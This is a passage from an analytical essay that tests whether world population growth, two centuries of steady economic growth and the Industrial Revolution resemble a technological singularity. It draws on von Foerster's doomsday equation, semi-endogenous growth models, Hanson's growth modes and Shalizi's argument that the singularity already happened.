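| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% |

For 1 July 2026 the equation gives nearly 480 billion people.

For more than thirty years, the real population was ahead of this supposedly alarmist curve. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found it still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), a commentary published the day before the date, dates the start of the shortfall to about 1993, but *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the growing divergence from the late 1970s. The dates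 differ partly because the growth rate can fall well before the total drops below the curve. In 1975 the equation's growth rate was already 1.9%, above the real average for the next 25 years, but the real population was so far ahead that the curve took about two decades to catch up.

The equation also fit the data less closely than it seemed to. It gives about 160 million people for the early ninth century, compared with 250 million in modern estimates. Later researchers who fitted the same kind of curve to newer data got exponents from 0.7 to 1. Demographers had objected from the start that the equation was suspiciously simple and had no proper model behind it.

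Von Foerster and colleagues defended the forecast by pointing out that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They said they were extending their evidence by only 4%, which is right in calendar time, but on their own curve the population had doubled about five times in the 1,960 years up to their paper and would have to double without limit in the remaining 67. They also reported that the equation, run backwards, puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, which is far earlier than the Big Bang.

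Population growth would have fallen below the curve because of limits on human reproduction before space ran out. The equation gives growth of 53% for 2024. Nearly 2 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people that year were women of roughly childbearing age. Even if every one of them had had a baby that year and nobody had died, the population would have grown by only about 24%.

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's hyperbola as an approximation to a more general law, in which the growth rate rises exponentially with population. The approximation works only while the feedback from population to growth is weak, and it fails as the feedback strengthens near the date when the hyperbola becomes infinite. This is a good reason to distrust the date, but it can't explain why growth slowed. Population grows even faster under the general law, so something else must have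 reversed the feedback.

Thorstad calls projecting hyperbolic population growth forward a "Malthusian mistake." The label is a little unfair to the 1960 paper. Thomas Malthus, an English economist, thought that population would press against the food supply, whereas the paper predicted that technology would keep everyone fed. It said of its authors' great-great-grandchildren, "They will be squeezed to death." Thorstad's substantive point still holds, because growth slowed within three years of the paper's publication even though almost two thousand years of data had fitted an accelerating curve.

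### Why the curve bent

Migration doesn't change the world's total population, so its growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate. Demographers call the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones the "demographic transition". Death rates fall first, and most of the growth happens between that fall and the later fall in birth rates.

Before the demographic transition, women had many children but a large share of them died young, so birth and death rates were nearly equal. Better food, hygiene and medicine then reduced deaths. Parents went on having large families for a time, because customs change slowly and few people had reliable contraception, so the gap between births and deaths widened. By 1960 the population had been growing faster and faster because more children were surviving, not because families were having more of them.

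Acceleration of this kind is limited because the death rate can't fall below zero. If births run at 4% of the population a year, growth can't exceed 4% even if nobody dies. The growth rate in the doomsday equation passes 4% in about 2002. To follow the equation after that, the population would also have needed a rising birth rate.

Birth rates fell instead. Once most children survived, parents no longer needed six births to raise three adults. Rising incomes and the move to cities made children more expensive, since city schooling costs money and children on farms may help with the work. Girls who stayed at school longer married and had children later, and contraception let couples stop at the number they wanted. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian article whose title means "The end of the world in two weeks?", blames the failed forecast on overlooking much the same changes.

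Women worldwide had an average of about four children each in the mid-1970s, 3.3 in 1990 and 2.25 in 2024. Each year about 132 million people are now born, or 1.6% of the population, and about 63 million die, or 0.8%. The birth rate is slightly under half its 1960 level. With the 1960 birth rate and today's death rate, the population would be growing by about 2.4% a year, which is faster than at the peak, so the fall in the birth rate accounts for the whole slowdown.

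The 1960 paper had assumed that the growth rate reflects the standard of living, so that a richer and better organised humanity would grow faster. This was a fair description while prosperity mainly prevented deaths, but it became false once prosperity mainly reduced births. Higher living standards then slowed population growth while there was still enough food and space for billions more people, whereas bacteria slow their growth when they run out of food.

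Population is therefore a limited guide to whether other accelerating growth will slow. Another process would slow for the same reason only if its own success removed the motive for more growth. Investors and engineers don't obviously want fewer good machines once they have some, so an argument that machine intelligence must level off has to rest on a different cause.

### Projections to 2100

Thorstad cites a 2019 UN projection of about 11 billion people in 2100. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then a slow decline to 10.2 billion by the end of the century. It estimates an 80% chance of a peak before 2100, up from about 30% a decade earlier. The UN Population Division still listed this edition as current in October 2026.

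Most of the growth still to come will be from population momentum. Births were high in the recent past, so many people are now reaching childbearing age, and the population would keep growing for decades even if each couple only replaced itself. The United Nations attributes about 1.4 billion people, or 79% of the increase expected by 2054, to this effect.

The UN's projection may prove too high. China's population is already some 9.6 million below the UN's expectation, according to *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. Wood Mackenzie also describes the UN's low-fertility scenario, in which world population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7 billion by 2100. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056, according to APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала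 ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*, a Russian news report. They think world fertility has probably dropped below the replacement level this year for the first time.

These differences matter a great deal for pensions and schools, but they have very little effect on the comparison with a singularity. Even the UN's main projection adds only a quarter to today's population, which is about a third of a doubling on a logarithmic scale.

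### Korotayev's turning point

Growth equations keep predicting infinite growth at dates in the 2020s, so the timing may be meaningful even though the infinity is not. The Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev argued in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018) that it marks a turning point, after which the pace of change will gradually slow.

He began with the milestones behind Kurzweil's chart, a list that runs from the formation of our galaxy to the decoding of DNA. By turning the gap between neighbouring milestones into a rate, he could fit a curve to the number of milestones per year:

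y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

On this curve, major changes occur roughly once every thousand years around the year 29 and once a century around 1829. A separate list by the physicist Alexander Panov gave a curve that becomes infinite in 2027, almost the same date as von Foerster's. Korotayev thought this agreement reflected a real regularity, but he saw no reason to expect technology to speed up by many orders of magnitude around those dates. He gives population as an example of what happens instead. Its hyperbolic rise gave way to a falling growth rate in the 1970s, he points out in IQ.HSE's *Andrey Korotayev in Tanzania*, published by his university in Moscow.

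World population supports half of his reading, because it shows that a long hyperbolic rise can end in a slowdown without an explosion. It doesn't support the idea that the turning point comes on the date when the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity. That date is about 2027, but the population growth rate peaked more than sixty years earlier, and the number of people added each year also peaked decades before it.

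*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) raises a more basic objection, which is that versions of these models that move in separate steps, as real generations do, have no singularity. The date at which the model reaches infinity would then come only from using a continuous equation, and would have practically no connection with any slowdown. The paper also warns that a model's date can fall close to a real event by coincidence. One fit to economic growth produced a singularity in 2005, close enough to the 2008 financial crisis to look like a successful prediction. Korotayev's charts stop at 2000, so they can't show whether his turning point occurs when predicted.

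### Whether a headcount is the right measure

Thorstad concludes that the sharp acceleration will end with "a relatively modest effect on total population". A critic can accept this and still reject the comparison, because total population is only one measure of what happened to people.

About a third of the world's people lived in towns and cities in 1950, and more than half do now. The total population grew a little over threefold in that time, so the number of city dwellers rose about fivefold. Consumption is spread even less evenly than people are. In Rhein-Zeitung's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, the German demographer Frank Swiaczny says that the wealthiest tenth of humanity accounts for about half of all resource use and the poorer half for less than a tenth. On those figures, an average person in the wealthiest tenth uses more than 25 times as much as an average person in the poorer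 half, so the effect of one more person on resource use can vary widely.

The objection shows that a small multiple in one quantity can accompany large changes in others. If a sixfold rise in population accompanied the move from villages to cities and the near disappearance of child death in rich countries, a sixfold rise in machine intelligence might accompany changes just as large. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss such a rise because six is a small number.

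Population growth since 1800 may not have caused the transformation in daily life. Medicine and better farming contributed to both, so the larger population is partly a symptom. Thorstad can also use the objection to support his own argument. If life changed far more than the population did, and most people still don't call that change a singularity, then the standard for a singularity is higher than he needed to claim.

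For the past two centuries, output per person is a better measure of how people live than population is, but it is less helpful for earlier periods. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) explains that one of the two main long-run series comes from the economist Brad DeLong. He used the modern relationship between income and population to estimate ancient incomes from ancient population figures, so switching to his series does not avoid relying on population.

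### Population on the four tests

Population passed the rate test for several centuries and has failed it since about 1963.

World population has grown by 0.9 factors of ten since 1800, and the UN's projected peak would bring the total to 1.0. The choice of starting date affects this total more than the forecast does. About 12,000 years ago the world had some 4 million people, so by 1963 the population had grown about 800-fold, or 2.9 factors of ten. Measured this way, most of the growth before the slowdown had happened by 1800, and Thorstad's paper starts even later, in 1900. Using the longer period makes the total rise look much larger, but it also means that the "short" burst of growth lasted about 12,000 years.

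Population growth looks least like a singularity in how well people could foresee it. Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023) notes that demographers predicted the slowdown. Their numbers were often wrong, and during the 1970s and 1980s the doomsday equation was more accurate than many of their projections. But someone born in 1927 saw the population triple by 2000, and people could have described even that change in advance as a more crowded version of the world they knew.

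In their 1960 paper, von Foerster and colleagues called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady. They calculated that it would have to halve the birth rate and reduce the average family to just over two children. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult and listed legislation and heavy taxes on large families among the possible means. The birth rate has since halved, and the average family is almost exactly the size they specified. Some governments pushed hard for smaller families, China's above all, but in most countries couples chose to have fewer children once they had the means and reasons to do so.

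People could influence population growth but could not stop it quickly, because population momentum continues it for decades. They may have less control over the decline. The United Nations estimates a 0.1% chance that fertility will return to 2.1 children per woman within thirty years in 24 countries where the population has already peaked and women have fewer than 1.4 children on average.

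## Two centuries of steady economic growth

Greater prosperity eventually slowed population growth, but people have kept producing more. In the richest countries, output per person has grown at nearly the same percentage rate for about 150 years, which is as close to exponential growth as any other long record in human affairs.

### The record since 1820

Gross world product is the world's total economic output in a year, adjusted for inflation. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated it at about $0.7 trillion in 1820 and $37 trillion in 2001, in dollars of 1990 purchasing power. The table gives average yearly growth rates, calculated from the figures in his *The World Economy* (2003).

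| Period | World output | World output per person | US output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| 1973–2001 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

World output rose about 53-fold from 1820 to 2001, and output per person rose about ninefold. If world output has grown by about 3% a year since then, it is now about 110 times its 1820 level.

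Growth in the world columns is uneven. Total output growth rose from under 1% a year to nearly 5%, then fell to about 3%, partly because industry reached different countries at different times. The American column is much steadier, even though it includes the Great Depression and two world wars. Economists often use the United States to represent the "frontier", the most developed economies, which depend on new technology for growth because they have few richer countries to copy. Tom Davidson's report on explosive growth for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, puts frontier growth at about 2% a year per person for the past 150 years. The American record is close to a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis.

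Writers sometimes confuse the 2% figure with growth in total world output. *Melancholy Hues* (Naudé 2023) gives around 2% a year for world output over the past century, but Maddison's totals imply about 3% between 1913 and 2001. Over a century, output grows 7-fold at 2% a year and 19-fold at 3%.

A quantity that grows at a constant rate g for t years is multiplied by (1 + g)^t:

- 2% for 150 years gives 1.02^150, or about 20-fold.
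- 3% for 200 years gives 1.03^200, or about 370-fold.

The second figure is well above what has happened since 1820, because world output grew by less than 3% a year for most of that time and by about 2.3% on average. The first figure is also sensitive to small changes in the growth rate, since growth of 1.8% a year would give only about a 15-fold rise.

Yearly gains in output per person have become much larger, even though the growth rate has not. On Maddison's figures, 2% growth would have added $49 to American output per person in 1870 and $559 in 2001. The singularity hypothesis requires the growth rate itself to rise, so frontier growth since 1870 is not even a mild example of what it describes.

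### Why more researchers have not meant faster growth

The steadiness is puzzling because research is supposed to drive growth, and the number of researchers has risen enormously. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They also calculated that research effort across the American economy has to double every 13 years to keep output per person growing at a constant rate.

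Semi-endogenous growth models, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, explain this by assuming that each advance makes the next one harder. Let A be the level of technology, S the number of researchers and θ a constant:

growth rate of A = θ·S / A^β

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In these models, output per person grows at the same rate as technology in the long run.

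If β were zero, the growth rate would be proportional to the number of researchers. Starting from 2% a year, with research effort doubling every 13 years, growth would have reached 64% a year after 65 years. Nothing like that has happened. If β is above zero, growth stays constant when the top and bottom of the fraction rise at the same rate, which gives

growth rate of A = (growth rate of S) / β

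With β = 2, for example, the number of researchers must grow by 4% a year to keep technology growing by 2%. On this account, steady progress has depended on exponential growth in research effort.

Most other explanations of constant growth require a coincidence. If the number of researchers is fixed, technology follows the equation for the hyperbolic family of curves, with −β in place of the exponent e. The growth rate then falls toward zero if β is even slightly above zero, and technology becomes infinite at a finite date if β is even slightly below it. Growth is constant only if β is exactly zero, which economists call a "knife-edge" condition. Open Philanthropy cites a 2007 proof by the economist Jakub Growiec that a wide class of growth models needs such a condition.

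The economist Pietro Peretto proposed in 2020 that markets keep growth balanced on the knife-edge by themselves. In his model, faster growth attracts new firms, which spread research more thinly and bring the growth rate back down. But the model requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, and it implies that output would become infinite if a government banned new firms. Davidson finds this hard to believe and thinks there is about a 75% chance that semi-endogenous models explain the recent period. Those models also have a weakness, because they require the number of researchers to keep growing at a constant rate.

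### What happens when population growth slows

For a while, the number of researchers can grow faster than the population, because countries can educate more people and move a larger share of them into research. This can't continue forever, since the share can't exceed 100%. In the long run, unless machines take over the research, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. World population now grows by about 0.8% a year. With β = 2, that would support technological growth of only about 0.4% a year.

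A shrinking population would have a more drastic effect. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones showed that if the population declines steadily in such a model, living standards do not just grow more slowly but level off. If the number of researchers falls by a fraction η each year, and technology starts out growing at a rate g₀, the total rise still to come is

(1 + β·g₀/η)^(1/β)

With β = 2, initial growth of 2% and a decline of 1% a year, this comes to the square root of 5, so technology would improve by a factor of about 2.2 and then stop. In these models, the end of rapid population growth therefore affects the economy after a delay.

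Forecasters who use other methods also tend to expect a slowdown. Liu and McKibbin (2025), in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, surveyed existing projections and found general agreement that growth in world output per person will keep slowing. In *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, Robert Gordon attributes the US slowdown to four "headwinds" that don't depend on ideas getting harder to find: an ageing population that works fewer hours, a plateau in education, rising inequality and rising public debt.

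In a survey that Open Philanthropy discusses, economists' mean forecast was that world output per person would grow by 2.1% a year up to 2100. All of them thought it 90% likely that average growth would stay below 5%. But the organisers had shown them growth data only for the 20th century and did not ask about explosive growth. The survey is therefore good evidence of what economists expect if the recent pattern continues, but weaker evidence about whether the pattern will continue.

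### An exponential curve has no special point

Kurzweil wrote that exponential growth is almost unnoticeable at first but turns explosive beyond the "knee of the curve". *Singularity is near* (2005), a post on a personal blog, replied that exponential curves do not have knees. The reason follows from the formula. Moving s years along an exponential curve gives

x₀·exp(g·(t + s)) = exp(g·s) × x₀·exp(g·t)

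The result is the original curve multiplied by a constant. Changing the numbers on the vertical axis would have the same effect, so every stretch of the curve has the same shape.

A chart can still appear to show a knee. Suppose we place it where the curve reaches a tenth of the chart's height. At 2% growth, that point is always about 116 years before the right-hand edge. The knee falls in about 1910 on a chart that ends in 2026, and in about 1810 on one that ends in 1926.

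In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his website The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly argues that if a singularity is the point where an exponential curve looks nearly vertical, it lies just ahead of every observer. Someone who drew the chart in 1800 would also have thought the singularity was about to happen. Kelly calls it a phantom that appears whenever anyone looks back along exponential growth.

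The argument is correct for exponential curves, but Kelly applied it too broadly. His main example was Kurzweil's chart of milestones, which fits a hyperbolic curve better, and a hyperbolic curve has a special date. The argument applies well to frontier output since 1870, but not to data in which the growth rate has been rising.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, accepted that an exponential curve looks the same at every point but said its effects do not. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. About ten years later, the same eightfold rise from 10 million to 80 million changed the world. Similarly, incomes in a country growing by 2% a year might reach the point at which most families can afford a car, though the country's growth chart would look the same before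 and after.

Commenting on a later version of the essay in Kelly's newsletter, a reader objected that a phase transition, such as water freezing, can happen suddenly while the underlying quantity changes smoothly. A reply that appears to be Kelly's accepted this and said that such a transition could come any day. The growth curve can't show the level at which one would happen, so anyone who expects one has to say which level matters and why.

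### Whether American output already follows an S-curve

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist Theodore Modis (2012) argued that frontier growth is not exponential. He fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to real American GDP. The logistic curve fit better, with a chi-square (a measure of misfit) of 1,112, compared with 3,250 for the exponential. He concluded that American growth would slow progressively from 2013 onward and could not contribute to a singularity around 2045.

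The logistic curve's better fit is less impressive than it looks, because an exponential curve is a logistic curve with an extremely high ceiling, so the logistic formula can always fit at least as well. The result also depends on the starting date. Modis's data began around 1930, which makes the fast growth of the mid-20th century look like the steep part of an S-curve. Maddison's longer record makes the later slowdown look more like a return to the earlier rate, since output per person grew by 1.8% a year before 1913 and 1.9% after 1973.

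Modis (2013), in *Long-term GDP forecasts and the prospects for growth*, made predictions that can now be checked. He fitted this curve to real output per person, in thousands of 2005 dollars:

X = 85.0 / (1 + exp(−0.029·(t − 2004.8))) − 1.6

The curve's ceiling for output per person is about $83,400, less than twice the 2012 level. The curve implies growth of about 1.3% in 2013, falling to about 1.1% by 2026. It implies a rise of 16% between 2012 and 2024, but actual output per person rose by nearly 25%.

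More recent figures are also above the curve. According to MFD.RU's *ВВП США в III квартале вырос на 4.3%* (2026), a Russian financial news report, total American output grew by 2.1% in 2025, about the same as in 2013. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Price Index* (2026) gives annual rates of 0.5%, 2.5% and 2.2% for the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Growth then rose to 4.3%, helped by investment in AI, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Together these quarters amount to growth of about 2.4% in a year. Even with a generous 1% subtracted for population growth, output per person grew faster than Modis's curve implies.

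One strong year can't refute a decades-long forecast, and Modis allowed a wide margin. His 90% range for the midpoint of the real curve was 1991 to 2020. His forecast for output in current dollars, not adjusted for inflation, was much more precise and has clearly failed. Its ceiling was about $63,800 per person, which the United States passed in 2019. He also expected prices to fall for a period, but Brown reports that consumer prices in October 2026 were 3.8% higher than a year earlier.

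Modis also has a more general argument that doesn't depend on American data. A logistic curve differs from its matching exponential by about 15% when it reaches 13% of its ceiling, so a trend that is just starting to bend has a ceiling about seven times its current level. If the trend hasn't started to bend, that figure is only a minimum. To get a maximum, Modis compares growth to a tree seedling, which rabbits can easily destroy until it reaches a tenth of its full height. He infers that a process can't seriously affect society before it has achieved a tenth of its final growth. But this limit rests only on an analogy between a seedling and an economy, and nothing in the logistic equation supports it.

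Kurzweil rejected the comparison in a reply published with Modis's chapter. He wrote that GDP is not an information technology and has nothing to do with his thesis, which concerns the price and performance of computing. He agreed that any single technology follows an S-curve but said that a new one takes over when the old one reaches its limit. Modis had already argued that a chain of S-curves also fits inside a larger S-curve. Neither claim establishes when the larger curve would reach its ceiling. If Kurzweil is right about GDP, two centuries of steady output growth are not evidence for or against his thesis.

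### China's years of 10% growth

China seems to contradict the idea that 2% a year is a normal growth rate. Its economy grew by nearly 10% a year for about three decades after 1978, enough to raise total output about 17-fold. Growth has since slowed to about 5%.

The usual explanation is catch-up. A poor country can buy machines that already exist and copy methods that other countries spent generations developing. As it gets closer to the technological frontier, it has less left to copy. *Multidecadal dynamics project slow 21st century economic growth and income convergence* finds that in many regions, growth in output per person rises and then declines as the region becomes richer. A model based on this pattern, using only what was known in 1980, could have predicted growth in the 2010s more accurately than the International Monetary Fund's short-term forecasts.

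China's experience shows that a very large society can keep working while output doubles every seven years or so. It is weaker evidence about equally fast growth in the richest countries. Chinese planners could visit Japan or the United States to see factories, motorways and the problems that came with them. The richest countries have no richer country to learn from, so the effects of growing 10% a year would be harder to foresee there.

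### Why even 2% a year can't last

Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, used a calculation about atoms to show that today's growth must be a passing phase. At 2% a year, the world economy would grow in 8,200 years by a factor of

1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time without going faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's. Karnofsky also cites an earlier limit, based on energy: if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would equal the combined output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

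Karnofsky wrote *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* in response to some readers' objection that people can create more value without using more material. The objection has some force, since a better song needs no more atoms than a worse one. But if the population stayed the same, the average person would have to gain more value every second than today's world economy produces in a billion years, and it is hard to see what that could mean for anything like a human life.

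Other readers asked why a limit thousands of years away should matter. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky answered that he tries to think like an observer billions of years old, to whom the current rate of growth has only just begun. This is a good reason not to treat 2% growth as the natural state of the world, but it doesn't help predict the next century. The limit leaves room for more than 230 more doublings, and growth could slow, stop or speed up long before reaching it.

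Faster growth would reach the same physical limit sooner. Karnofsky calculates that an economy doubling every year could continue for at most about 250 years, and one doubling every month for at most about 20. This limit does not rule out an explosion in machine intelligence, because a thousandfold rise, the upper end of Loosemore and Goertzel's minimum for one, takes only ten doublings. If growth in intelligence stops early, the cause will probably be something other than a shortage of atoms.

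### Steady growth on the four tests

Frontier output per person has failed the rate test since about 1870. Total world output passed it, with interruptions, until sometime between 1950 and 1975, and has failed it since.

Economic growth is a better comparison in the size of the increase. World output has grown by about 2.0 factors of ten since 1820, more than twice as much as population since 1800. American output per person has grown by about 1.3 factors of ten since 1870. If a hundredfold rise were enough on its own to make a singularity, the world economy would already have had one. World output is still rising, and at 3% growth it increases by another factor of ten every 78 years.

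People have foreseen steady growth surprisingly well. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written early in the Great Depression, John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. American output per person is now about six times its 1930 level. His prediction of a working week of about fifteen hours was less accurate. Still, he foresaw the broad outline of a richer society nearly a century ahead, which is longer than the test requires.

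Governments have partial control over growth. A central bank can slow an economy within a year or two by raising interest rates, but no government of a frontier country has found a way to raise the long-run rate much above 2%. Stopping growth for good would be possible in principle, but very hard to agree on. Naudé considers it politically infeasible to shrink the economy deliberately, even to protect the environment, because doing so would hurt working people. Voters or governments could still change their minds.

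## The Industrial Revolution as a break in growth

Growth of 2% or 3% a year is normal only by modern standards. DeLong finds in *The Reality of Economic Growth* that output per worker hardly grew for millennia before about 1500. The growth rate must have risen steeply before the steady growth of the past 150 years. That rise, which historians associate with the Industrial Revolution, is the strongest candidate for a past singularity.

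### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson describes history as a sequence of growth modes, long periods in which the economy grew at a roughly constant rate. He tested this idea in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), using estimates of world output over two million years. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, earlier work over such long spans had used population instead of output.

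Hanson had 54 data points, mostly from DeLong's series, whose early figures rest on population estimates. For the period before 10,000 BCE, he relied on genetic evidence, which suggests that humans had about 10,000 ancestors two million years ago.

The modern end of the series is also a problem because it depends partly on a rough adjustment for new kinds of goods. DeLong (1998) estimated that about three-quarters of world spending went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. To account for them, he multiplied the rise in output per person since 1800 by four, which he admitted doing "somewhat arbitrarily". In the series that Hanson used, world output rose 37-fold during the 20th century, compared with about 19-fold at the growth rate implied by Maddison's totals. A fourfold adjustment over two centuries averages a doubling per century, which accounts for the difference.

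Hanson's simplest model adds several exponential curves together:

world output = A₁·exp(g₁·t) + A₂·exp(g₂·t) + …

A fast-growing term may start out too small to notice, but it eventually outgrows the others and determines the growth rate of the whole economy. Four terms fit the data with an average error of 1.8%. The yearly rates in the table follow from Hanson's doubling times.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Yearly growth | Largest term from | Doublings of output |
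|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 0.0003% | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 0.08% | 4700 BCE | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1.2% | 1730 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 4.7% | 1903 | over 6.3 |

Growth became about 270 times faster between foraging and farming, and nearly 60 times faster between farming and industry.

Hanson had trouble interpreting the 58-year mode. It seems to be an extra term, included only because the change from farming to industry took longer than a simple sum of farming and industrial growth would predict. In such a sum, an industrial sector that starts as 1% of a farming economy and doubles every 15 years makes up half of the economy after about a century.

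### How quickly one mode replaced another

Hanson preferred a version that lets each transition be sudden or gradual. It combines an old mode x and a new mode y like this:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a = 1, output is the sum of the two modes. When a is large, output is close to whichever mode is larger, so the economy switches abruptly from one to the other. When a is close to zero, the change is very slow. The economy's growth rate is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a.

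This version needs only three modes, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. The best value of a is 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. With these values, the weight on farming took about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90%, while the weight on industry takes about 430 years, from the early 1800s to the 2230s. The Industrial Revolution was therefore faster in calendar time but much more gradual relative to the growth it brought, since 2,400 years is less than three doublings of a farming economy and 430 years is nearly 70 doublings at industry's full speed.

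Hanson's explanation is that farming competed with foraging for land and labour and pushed it out. But industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm tools.

He also tested both versions by fitting them to data from before 1900 and comparing their forecasts with the actual 37-fold rise over the next century. The simple sum gave a 35-fold rise, and his preferred version gave a 22-fold rise. Growth since 2000 is also evidence against the preferred version, which implies about 5% a year in 2000 and 5.5% in 2020, on the way to more than 11%. World output has actually grown by about 3% a year, or a little under 4% with DeLong's allowance for new goods.

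A smooth hyperbolic curve can also describe much of this history, and *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* leaves open whether the record shows a new growth mode or continuous acceleration. Under either interpretation, the growth rate rose enormously.

### Projecting the next growth mode

Hanson then asked when another growth mode might arrive and how fast the economy would grow in it. He assumed that the next transition would resemble earlier ones in how many times the economy doubles beforehand and in how much faster it grows afterwards.

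In the 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, Robin Hanson counted nine doublings of the world economy under foraging, seven under farming and ten so far under industry. By that standard, a new mode of growth is already overdue. The largest animal brains doubled in size about 16 times before humans appeared, and if industry lasts for as many doublings, the next mode should arrive by around 2075. Hanson expected growth to become 60 to 250 times faster, so that the world economy would double in between a week and a month.

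This range doesn't match the article's 15-year doubling time for today's economy, since dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives about three months and three weeks. The range better fits the 6.3-year doubling time of Hanson's preferred model, which has since overestimated growth. The 1998 paper's forecast is even bolder, with doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the December 2000 version, Hanson wrote of doubling times of days, though he said the evidence only "weakly suggests" this.

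We can test the method on the past by imagining a forecaster in 1700 who knew the growth rates of foraging and farming and assumed that the next change would resemble the last one. Growth had been about 270 times faster under farming than under foraging, so the forecaster would have expected the next mode to double about every three years. If farming lasted for as many doublings as foraging, the new mode would arrive in about 2800. This forecast would have put the change roughly a thousand years too late and made the new growth rate about five times too fast. It would still have been better than assuming that growth would stay at the farming rate forever.

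With only two past transitions, or three if we count brains, the method can show little more than that another jump is possible. Hanson seems to have been less certain than the article suggests. Unhappy with its bold opening, he wrote on his blog that his last draft had said there "may" be a change just as dramatic as farming and industry. The published text says he expects a more dramatic one.

### Whether these changes were singularities

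Hanson counts the arrivals of farming and industry as singularities because he defines a singularity as an overwhelming departure from earlier trends, followed by uneven and very rapid change. He thinks the beginning of the universe and the first animal brains may also qualify.

The philosopher behind the trilemma compares Hanson to Humpty Dumpty in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who uses "glory" to mean a knockdown argument because he has decided it does. On this view, Hanson could avoid confusion by replacing "singularity" with "paradigm shift" or "an overwhelming departure from prior trends". The complaint has some merit, since a reader who accepts that there have been two singularities may be more willing to believe in a third, even one supposed to involve machines that nobody can understand or control.

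Hanson's definition is specific enough to exclude fire, writing and computers, because each arrived within a growth mode and left its growth rate roughly unchanged. His usage is also close to von Neumann's. But a sharp rise in the growth rate can't establish that people lost foresight or control, so Hanson's definition captures only part of what Vinge meant.

### Shalizi's singularity in the past

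The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that the singularity is already over. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a short blog post, he identifies it with the Industrial Revolution, or "the long nineteenth century", and says that it had ended by the close of 1918. The title comes from relativity, where the past light cone contains every event that could have affected us by now. Shalizi finds six features of the supposed future singularity in this period:

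- Technology grew exponentially but so unpredictably that even geniuses could not forecast it far ahead.
- Human life changed in a profound and disorienting way, including people's minds, societies and natural surroundings.
- Age-old limits of space and time disappeared.
- People embraced the fusion of humanity and machines.
- Vast, inhuman systems of information processing and control appeared, by which he means markets and modern bureaucracies.
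- These systems had a relentless tendency to expand and to draw in more of the world.

Markets and bureaucracies are his most interesting match because they resemble the superhuman agents in Vinge's version. Nobody fully understands a national economy, and it can ruin people no one meant to harm. But it consists of people, who can go on strike or change its laws. The fusion with machines is a weaker match. A mill worker who had to keep pace with a loom had not merged with it as a person with a computer in her brain might.

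Growth figures also fit badly with an end in 1918. World output grew fastest between 1950 and 1973, and most people still lived by farming in 1918. DeLong, discussing Shalizi's essay, divides the change into two stages: 1750 to 1870, which opened up the possibilities, and 1870 to 2010, which set the patterns into which the human world is likely to grow.

According to a reply to Shalizi in The New Atlantis, a singularity can't be the one believers hope for if people can debate whether it happened. This is a good answer to anyone who expects an unmistakable transformation, but it works less well against the event horizon comparison, which allows for a crossing that nobody notices. People also did notice industrialisation. Naudé recounts that workers broke machines and poets complained about science. They disagreed about what the change meant and where it would lead.

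### The slow start in Britain

If industrialisation was a sudden break in growth, the break should be visible in Britain, which industrialised first. The economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole thought in 1962 that they had found one. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised the figures down in *Output Growth and the British Industrial Revolution* (1992). The table gives approximate yearly growth in total British output from both sets of estimates.

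| Period | Deane and Cole | Crafts and Harley |
|---|---|---|
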